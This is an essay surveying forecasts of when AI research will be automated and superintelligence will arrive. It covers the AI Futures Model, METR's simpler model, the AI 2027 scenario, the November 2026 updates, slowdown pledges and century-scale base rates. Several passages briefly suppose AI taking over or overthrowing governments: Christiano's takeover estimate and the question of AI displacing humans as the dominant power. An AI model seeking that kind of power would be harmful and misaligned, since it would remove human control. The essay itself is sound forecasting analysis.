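For the revenue method, the forecasters fit a curve linking scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves an AC. If revenue grows sixfold a year, which is in the middle of the range they consider likely, a tenfold error in that guess moves the date by about fifteen months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company uses to serve customers,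 as well as on capability.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and already had expectations about the answer. They say they tried not to look at results while choosing, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. All three trends also cover the same few years of unusually fast progress and would probably slow down together.

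In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, used the model and got a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again in November.

### Automating research taste

The second stage, from an AC to a SAR, depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves.

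The forecasters are very unsure how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour but no extra chips. In December their 90% range ran from 2 to about 200 times, so automating all the coding could barely matter or could transform the company.

Under the December settings, the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median one, so each standard deviation of taste multiplies what a researcher gets from an experiment by about 1.5. AI's taste improves by a certain number of standard deviations whenever effective compute grows by a given factor. The forecasters estimated that number from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

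Direct evidence about AI's research taste arrived in 2026, with early results from a test by P-Zero Research. After seeing them, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his figure for the best researchers from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo was already using 3 for the rate of improvement. Halstead reports that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in the early results, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The models produced useless evaluations in METR's test, which is a reason not to assume they are equally good at choosing what to study.

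Above the human range, the scale is an extrapolation. On the December settings, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much out of each experiment. Nobody has worked with such a researcher, so nobody can check whether the factor of 1.5 per standard deviation still holds. The model limits how good taste can get, but that limit is also a guess.

### What the model gives for the gap

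In the third stage, after a SAR, better taste alone doesn't keep progress accelerating in Lifland's median case from December. Each doubling of the speed-up in AI research takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the model the group had used for *AI 2027*, each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took six months in both models, five doublings would take 45 months in the newer one and 17 in the older one. The newer model's doublings come sooner than this because the company keeps getting more chips.

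With Lifland's settings, 26% of the December simulations went from an AC to ASI in under a year, close to his own estimate of 30%. For under three years, the simulations gave 43% and he estimated 60%, so it would be wrong to quote his figure as a result of the model. He thought unknown problems would probably slow progress, but that the model also omitted factors that would speed it up by more. AI companies could automate chip production, and with abundant labour they could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Faster chip production would matter most in the runs where software progress fades, which helps to explain why he raised the three-year figure more than the one-year figure.

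The length of the gap depends most on how fast AI's taste improves. Slow improvement can stretch the gap to well over six years, and so can a large distance between the best AI researcher and an AI that matches top experts in every field. Another uncertain input is how much research would slow down with a tenth of the chips, which indicates how much the company depends on experiments. These are mostly facts about a company that doesn't exist yet, so Kokotajlo expected disputes about how to model takeoff to matter more in 2026 than new data.

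The August revision made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately, but now the company has to train a model with it first. Halstead still worried that other delays were missing, so he made the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months in a random quarter of simulations. He also capped that step at two, five or ten years in many simulations, because automated chip research should make very long gaps unlikely. The numbers in both adjustments are his guesses.

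The date depends on the model's structure as well as its inputs. Between April and December 2025, the group's changes to its model moved its forecast for its main coding milestone back by about three to five years, more than the new evidence did. One of the largest corrections concerned diminishing returns. The older model had assumed, without the forecasters noticing, that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, even though ideas get harder to find.

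### METR's simpler model

Kwa's answer to this complexity was to build a model with 8 inputs instead of 33. He was particularly concerned that one input to the AI Futures Model, which sets whether time-horizon doublings get easier, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he leaves out time horizons and research taste and models the share of AI research that AI can do, f:

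f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)ᵛ

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the work, and v controls how quickly automation increases as AI improves. In the model, AI does its share of the work instantly, so if f is the fraction automated, human researchers get 1 / (1 − f) times as much done, or a hundred times as much at 99% automation. Kwa deliberately made the cautious assumption that automation never reaches 100%.

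Kwa's equation is closely related to the simple uplift model. If uplift is 1 / (1 − f), then uplift minus one is f / (1 − f), the left side of his equation. Uplift minus one therefore doubles at regular intervals when effective compute grows at a steady rate. In Kwa's model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and computing power 2.6-fold, which together give the thirteenfold growth in effective compute. With v in the middle of his range, uplift minus one doubles about every nine months.

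Suppose AI could do a third of the work in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.5x. Reaching 99% from there would take 7.6 doublings, or almost six years, which leads to late 2031. Kwa's full simulations give a slightly later median, in 2032, partly because he expects growth in computing power and staff to slow down after 2029.

The same arithmetic gives Kokotajlo earlier dates, mainly because his doubling time is five months instead of nine. With his August inputs, uplift reaches 100x in May 2029, about three years before Kwa's median. The comparison is rough, since Kokotajlo's uplift is for coding alone, while Kwa's is for all AI research and works like extra staff. But they disagree mostly about how quickly better AI turns into useful help, which companies could measure by repeating uplift studies every few months.

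Kwa found that his dates depend mainly on v and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Either one alone would have to be extreme to delay 99% automation past 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will give a SAR before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress, or unless growth in chips and staff slows around 2030 and companies also find no new methods worth spending on.

Kwa's confidence depends on drawing the inputs independently, so that slow automation rarely coincides with fast-rising difficulty. The two could easily occur together, because if much of AI research is hard to automate, the same work might also be where new ideas are hardest to find. Late dates would then be more likely than in his simulations. Kwa also says that he spent only about 15 hours on the project, that the inputs are educated guesses, and that he can't test the model on earlier years because AI did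 so little of the research before 2025.

Kwa's model isn't built to date superintelligence, and it leaves out superhuman research taste, which could make progress after full automation much faster. Most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. He takes this as a sign that extremely powerful AI is likely in the 2030s even if the fast feedback loop in the AI Futures Model never starts.

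METR's later findings at Anthropic are somewhat hard to reconcile with Kwa's model, which gives labour a small role in research (an exponent of at most 0.35). If Cotra is right that Anthropic's algorithms are improving at least 2.5 times as fast as before, and labour is the only cause, this exponent requires a fourteenfold increase in labour. AI would already be doing 93% of the research, compared with Kwa's estimate of 25–50% in January. Either labour matters more than he assumed, which would make his date earlier, or much of the acceleration came from extra chips, as Tadepalli argues.

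## How likely is superintelligence by the end of 2027?

The best-known prediction of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. The agents overtake human programmers, then human AI researchers, and then become superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues put all three steps within months of each other in 2027 because they expected automated research at each step to speed up the next.

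The team chose 2027 as the most likely single year, not as its median. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

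The team moved its dates later over the rest of 2025. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2031 when the scenario was published, 2033 by July and 2035 by November. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that the dates had started to move earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project judged that events were unfolding about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

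In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%. Less than three months later, the lowest estimate in the group was 35%.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR during 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's findings influenced them most. By their reading, AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

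They used several methods to date a SAR.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Assume that research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
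| Davidson's toy model, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For the index, the forecasters get December if they trust the staff's reports, and July if they assume that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. The second assumption implies that the speed-up is growing faster, because all of it would have appeared within twelve months.

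Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the six estimates are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's assessment, Anthropic's staff polls and Anthropic's own figures, so a mistake about Anthropic would affect most of them. The first three leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes their dates too late if the feedback loop is working. Staff probably exaggerate in the polls, which would make the dates based on those polls too early.

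The February date comes from the full model, which does include further automation, but it needs the most caution. In August the model had given a speed-up of 1.7 less than a 4% chance at best. Keeping only the runs that match is reasonable if the model was right and reality happens to be one of its rare fast runs. But a surprise this large is also a reason to think that the model was wrong. Suppose someone in August had given it a 90% chance of being right, and thought that if it was wrong, the speed-up had a 30% chance of reaching 1.7. The chance that the model is right would then fall to

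(0.9 × 4%) ÷ (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%) ≈ 55%

A better model might give an earlier or later date. Lifland and colleagues considered whether the fault lay in the model's inputs or its structure, but reached no strong conclusion.

Some implications of the matching runs can already be checked. In the median matching run, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. The *TasteVal* results are consistent with that, but Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method suggests otherwise.

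The 1.7 figure is uncertain too. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be 1.06 times the old rate at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06) at the low end and 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4) at the high end. The forecasters also assumed the lower figure for May in the stricter version of their filter, which gave a later SAR. This evidence reasonably supports a SAR during 2027 if the 1.7 is about right, but a SAR by February would require nearly everything to go fast.

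### From TED-AI to superintelligence

The November forecast does not cover anything after TED-AI. The next table shows the chance of ASI before 2028, calculated by summing over possible arrival dates for TED-AI, with some invented inputs. If TED-AI arrives in 2027, it has a 20% chance of arriving in the first half of the year and an 80% chance in the second. The second half is more likely because a SAR has to come first. Within each half, every month is equally likely. Once TED-AI has arrived, ASI has the same chance of arriving in each month, provided it has not already arrived.

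| Median time from TED-AI to ASI | If TED-AI has a 35% chance | If 50% | If 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 27% | 35% |
| 6 months | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1 year | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 years | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The upper rows are probably more relevant for someone who accepts the group's forecast for TED-AI, since TED-AI in 2027 would mean that research was already moving very fast. With a median gap of six months to a year, the chance of ASI before 2028 is between 7% and 23%. A much higher estimate requires both a gap of only a few months and a high chance of TED-AI.

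Davidson's toy model is the only method in the update that explicitly gives a date for superintelligence itself. It puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026, if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. A forecaster who gives that condition a 50% chance, and superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if the condition holds, would estimate a 25% chance overall.

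Before METR's assessment, Alexander published estimates of both when AGI will arrive and how long superintelligence will take to follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He then estimates the wait from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, giving a 25% chance that it takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than four. Spreading his 25% for AGI evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2027, and interpolating between his estimates of the wait, gives about a 4% chance of AI beyond the geniuses by the end of 2027.

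He expects the gap to be fairly short because in many fields AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. But he points out that training data makes it easier to improve within the human range than beyond it. An AI that beats experts in a contest may also be superhuman at some parts of the job and very bad at others.

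Alexander also gives a 25% chance that a more extreme superintelligence follows AGI within two years. This one could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own labs and factories. By the same arithmetic, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is about 2%. He would presumably give higher figures for all of these after November, but his probability for ASI would still be much lower than for AGI unless he also shortened his estimate of the time between them.

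### Other forecasts made after METR's assessment

Paul Christiano gives one of the highest figures for superintelligence itself. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview of 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel's summary describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

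That year ends in mid-November 2027, so Christiano's figure for the end of 2027 should be a few points higher. His figure is for something close to ASI, so it is more aggressive than it looks next to the 35–65% for TED-AI. In the table above, the chance of ASI reaches about one in three only with the highest chance of TED-AI and the shortest gap. Christiano separately estimates the risk that AI takes over within a year as closer to 10% than to 1%. This is lower partly because superintelligence might exist without taking over, and partly because the estimate allows for precautions that slow development.

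Christiano was the main advocate of a gradual takeoff in 2018, so this number doesn't depend on him expecting a sudden leap. He argues that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could outcompete people in the outside world even without real-world data. Patel questioned the evidence, asking why revenue growth is slowing if the pace of AI progress has doubled. In the AI Futures Project's August analysis, revenue had risen in step with the capability index, so faster progress should have brought faster revenue growth. Prices and a shortage of chips for serving customers could explain the difference, but so could benchmark gains that customers don't value much.

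Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. In his first response to METR's assessment, he noted that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and listed several ways the extrapolation could fail, such as mistaken estimates or new bottlenecks. Small changes in the rate of acceleration greatly change the date, so he wants plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. He also thinks that many people who revised their forecasts in November were partly reacting late to old evidence, because they had ignored months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

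Tadepalli calls superintelligence in 2027 unlikely. He counts TED-AI as superintelligence, so he disagrees with the forecast of 35–65%. He gives no number, but "unlikely" could mean 30%, which would put him quite close to the most cautious member of the AI Futures Project. He objects to reading too much into METR's assessment, on grounds of experiment compute and data from other fields, and he thinks people are updating too quickly and in a suspiciously one-sided way. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion over three years, so his chance for 2027 alone must be lower.

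The heads of AI companies describe superintelligence as close, but in their latest statements they don't give a probability for 2027. On a podcast released on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). The singularity has no agreed threshold, and Altman gave no date for it. He said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on its speed and extent.

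Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successors without human help but might be able to in the near future (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic had earlier made a more definite forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's analysis judged unlikely. With early 2027 only weeks away, Amodei's account of what AI can't yet do fits that analysis better than it fits Anthropic's forecast.

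Like their researchers, company leaders have inside knowledge and a financial interest. Altman's call for limits is somewhat more credible than an ordinary boast because they would restrict his own company, but it doesn't specify how soon "near" is.

### Sceptics who did not change their minds

Naam (2026) explained his doubts about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. He was still sceptical on 21 November, after the assessment and the AI Futures Project's update. His main reason is that AI does much worse on messy work inside companies than on benchmarks.

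*AI 2027* does especially badly in this comparison. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 111, or almost seven doublings, would put reality more than two years behind the scenario. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than in the scenario or on METR's benchmark trend.

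Lifland and colleagues, however, estimate that reality is five months ahead of the same scenario. They measure how much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic, while Naam measures the length of real tasks that AI can finish reliably at two other companies. Both could be right if researchers get a lot of value from AI by dividing their work into short pieces and checking the results. But a SAR has to work without researchers doing this. If AI still can't be trusted with long, messy projects, a large speed-up today is weaker evidence for full automation next year than the November forecast suggests.

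Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to the chain of inference from automated tasks to an intelligence explosion. He was responding in September to a chart of research automation at Anthropic, apparently the same data that the November update extrapolates to a SAR in late 2027. Even if AI can do every task that anyone can write down, he expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. It is also unclear how much users have gained.

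Narayanan also warns that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down. If everyone uses similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, and it can take years to see which results mattered.

METR's assessment came after Narayanan's note and weakens one part of it. He doubted that automating tasks would speed up progress, but Anthropic's models do seem to have improved faster, at least on work with clear instructions and easily graded results. His doubt about the next step is harder to answer, because METR found AI helping researchers, and extending a chart of automated tasks to 100% doesn't show that the work between those tasks will disappear as well. The AI Futures Project would reply that research taste covers much of this work and is improving too. The disagreement is testable, since a company with a true SAR should progress faster without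 its human researchers than the world's best researchers could without AI.

The philosopher Dan Williams takes a less sceptical position, separating where AI is heading from how quickly it will get there. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay of 22 November, Williams (2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into claims about self-improving AI, superintelligence and a transformed world, and notes that each combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can accept all of the directions and still give superintelligence by the end of 2027 a very low probability, because a deadline thirteen months away leaves little room for error about the speed.

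### What a slowdown does to the 2027 figure

All the higher forecasts are based on the assumption that companies keep going at close to full speed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

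In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and use the improvements in the run that starts in January.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the leading company did this throughout the takeoff, it would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that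 the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than one waiting period because the wait applies to each new AI model. But it is shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

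The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait severely inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six such waits would delay that point by 84 days only if research stopped completely during each one.

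These delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. But even a month noticeably changes a forecast for the end of 2027, because most of the probability lies near the end of the year. The middle case in the table above has a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028, a median gap of six months and an 18% chance of ASI. Delaying every ASI date by two or three days lowers the 18% by about a third of a percentage point. A delay of 37 days lowers it to 13%, and a delay of 126 days lowers it to 5%. However, Anthropic is the only company that has promised even the 14-day wait, and its promise has little effect on the date if a rival is close behind and doesn't wait.

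A larger slowdown would probably need government action. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or required by law, would delay TED-AI by at least a year. The panel's combined forecast implies a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight. Oscar calculates that this moves the AI Futures Project's median dates for TED-AI back by seven to nine months.

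As a rough illustration, suppose the delay is six weeks in half the cases and seven months in the other half. In the same example, the chance of ASI before 2028 is 12% with the shorter delay and 2% with the longer one, so the overall chance falls from 18% to 7%.

The true reduction is probably smaller, because a slowdown is less likely if AI is advancing fast enough to produce superintelligence in 2027, which would leave governments only months to respond. Four of the panel's forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that the US government would impose even a one-month delay, while another four gave 55–70%, and the lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner. Federal action would need the support of either the president or two thirds of both houses of Congress. Several forecasters also doubted that the United States would slow down for long if China was catching up. A catastrophe caused by AI could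 change that quickly, and the panel thought it would make an industry-wide slowdown more likely.

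## How likely is superintelligence within a hundred years?

An estimate of the chance of superintelligence by December 2126 depends mainly on whether something will prevent it altogether and how much weight to give the fact that AI research hasn't produced it yet. The length of the gap after AGI hardly affects the estimate. A four-month delay would wipe out most of the chance of superintelligence in 2027 but makes no visible difference by 2126.

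### Seventy years without success

Most histories date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the field has gone about 70 years without building a superintelligence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this, where someone knows only how often an event has happened so far. His own example was whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and it begins by considering every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, equally likely. After n failures in a row,

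chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 2)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

With n at 70, the chance of superintelligence is 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and 100/171, or 58%, for the next hundred.

A constant 1.4% chance each year would give a 75% chance of superintelligence within a century. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure because each further year of failure is evidence that the task is harder. If 99 more years pass without superintelligence, the chance for the hundredth year is 0.6%.

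The simpler alternative is to assume a constant hazard rate, h, the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. The chance over a century is then 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰, which is 39% if h is 0.5%, 63% if it is 1%, 87% if it is 2% and over 99% if it is 5%. Nobody could tell from next year's outcome whether a 1% or a 2% forecast was right, but over a century the two differ by about 23 percentage points.

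Nobody knows the hazard rate, which is the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Averaging the possible rates before calculating the chance over a century gives too high an answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, or very hard, with a rate of 0.2%. The average is 5.1%, which would make superintelligence almost certain within a century if it stayed constant. But her beliefs imply a chance of only about 59%, because if the problem is very hard, the chance of solving it within a hundred years is just 18%. After thirty years without success, she would be almost sure that it is very hard, and her estimate of the hazard rate would have fallen to 0.6%.

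### Davidson's priors

Laplace's rule would have given AI researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is an absurd starting point. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) keeps the idea of learning from failure but uses a more sensible starting point. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

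His main change is to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower one. To choose it, he looks at other ambitious projects, such as technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years. He settles on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and calls all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is m / (n + m + N − 1). The table applies this formula to 70 years of failure.

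| Chance of success in the first year | Chance for the next year | Chance for the next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

Seventy years without success lower the 1-in-300 estimate only slightly, from 0.33% to 0.27% a year, because anyone who started with that estimate already expected the job to take centuries. A low forecast from this method therefore comes mostly from what the forecaster believed before the research began.

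The number of AI researchers or the computing power they use may also be a better thing to count than calendar years. Both have grown enormously, so if each fixed percentage increase in either one counts as a trial, recent years contain many more trials than the 1960s did. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts research effort and 15% when he counts computing power. He combines the three, gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low and high estimates of 5% and 35% for 2100. The chance of superintelligence by either date would be lower.

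These numbers are much lower than those from models that use evidence about AI itself. When Epoch AI compared published forecasts, the priors gave a median date after 2100, while Cotra's model based on the brain's computing power gave 2052.

Davidson says that his method leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is getting there. It treats 2026 like 1966, as another year in which nobody built AGI. But VentureBeat has reported that AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI is measurably speeding up its own development. If this evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within a century as in one where it doesn't, a prior of 21% becomes 73%. The factor of ten is invented, but any factor of four or more would put the chance above one half. The base rate alone is therefore too weak to support a low forecast now. It does show that a forecast of 90%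 has to rest mainly on recent progress, and anyone who makes one should be able to explain why this progress will lead all the way to superintelligence.

### Forecasts for 2100

Few people have published forecasts that reach this far, and most of those forecasts concern AGI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated their forecasts in teams for four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports their answers about AI. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests, collected estimates from eight of its members. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks trying to resolve their disagreements.

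| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 75% by 2100 |
| Tournament, experts | Same | 85% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Transformative AI exists, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | AI passes for a well-informed human when judges try hard to unmask it | 81% by 2100 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% by 2100 |
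| Rosenberg and colleagues, worried group | Same | 88% by 2100 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | 90% by 2085 |

None of these milestones is superintelligence, and Lifland's comes before AGI. His 90% date is also partly a judgment call. He moved it from 2062, the AI Futures Project's model result, to 2085 to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. The table's figures for AGI or something close to it range from 75% to 90%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a similar figure of 80% before 2100.

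The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the tournament's question about Bostrom. The organisers later asked a larger group about AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as much. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, whereas the chance on the earlier question was 21% by 2050. The same group put the chance of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although a later deadline can't make an event less likely. As Hadshar says, these views appear inconsistent. Samotsvety's very good record comes mostly from questions settled within a year.

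The two 81% figures from Samotsvety are also easy to confuse. The 2022 figure assumes that no catastrophe comes first. In a similar forecast that year without this assumption, the group gave 73%. If the milestones in these two 2022 forecasts are about equally hard to reach, the forecasters thought there was roughly a 10% chance that a catastrophe would prevent a success that would otherwise have come by 2100.

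Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species. This question comes closer to superintelligence, and the two groups no longer agreed. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought AI would very likely outperform humans in nearly every economically relevant domain this century, but would probably not dominate the world for another four centuries. Some of them expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities.

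This question is about power, so 2450 isn't quite a date for superintelligence. People might keep a superintelligence under control, or it might advise them without ruling them. Still, the respondents were informed and had each spent dozens of hours on the subject, and their answers show that someone can put a 90% chance on something like AGI without putting a high chance on what comes after it.

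### Arguments that it is impossible

Some researchers think machines can never match human intelligence, which would rule out superintelligence too. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows too fast to be feasible as the problem gets bigger. They imagine an engineer who has plenty of examples of how people behaved in different situations and must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that predicts the behaviour at least slightly better than chance.

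The proof links this task to a puzzle that complexity theorists already know to be intractable. The solver receives a stream of data and a promise that either a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and must say which is true. An efficient method for the engineer's task would also solve the puzzle efficiently, so no such method can exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the last step doesn't follow. That step works only if the engineer's method can learn from any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data scrambled by a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is far more structured. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would apply equally well to telling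 dark images from light ones, or to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof fails to show AGI is impossible, not to have proved that AGI is possible.

The theorem also concerns learning to imitate people from examples of their behavior, so even a sound version would not rule out a machine that learns by trial and error and solves problems in its own way.

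*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) similarly argues that deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof is an extremely hard computational problem in general, so it will be inherently difficult for machines that people can actually build. Two years later, according to VentureBeat, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the Riemann hypothesis isn't an arbitrary statement. But mathematicians face the same limits, and they don't care about arbitrary statements. A problem can be intractable in general even when most of the cases people want to solve are manageable.

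Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue instead from the nature of the brain, which they regard as a complex system, like the weather, whose behaviour mathematics can't predict accurately. They think that building a machine with human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain in software, and that emulating it requires such predictions.

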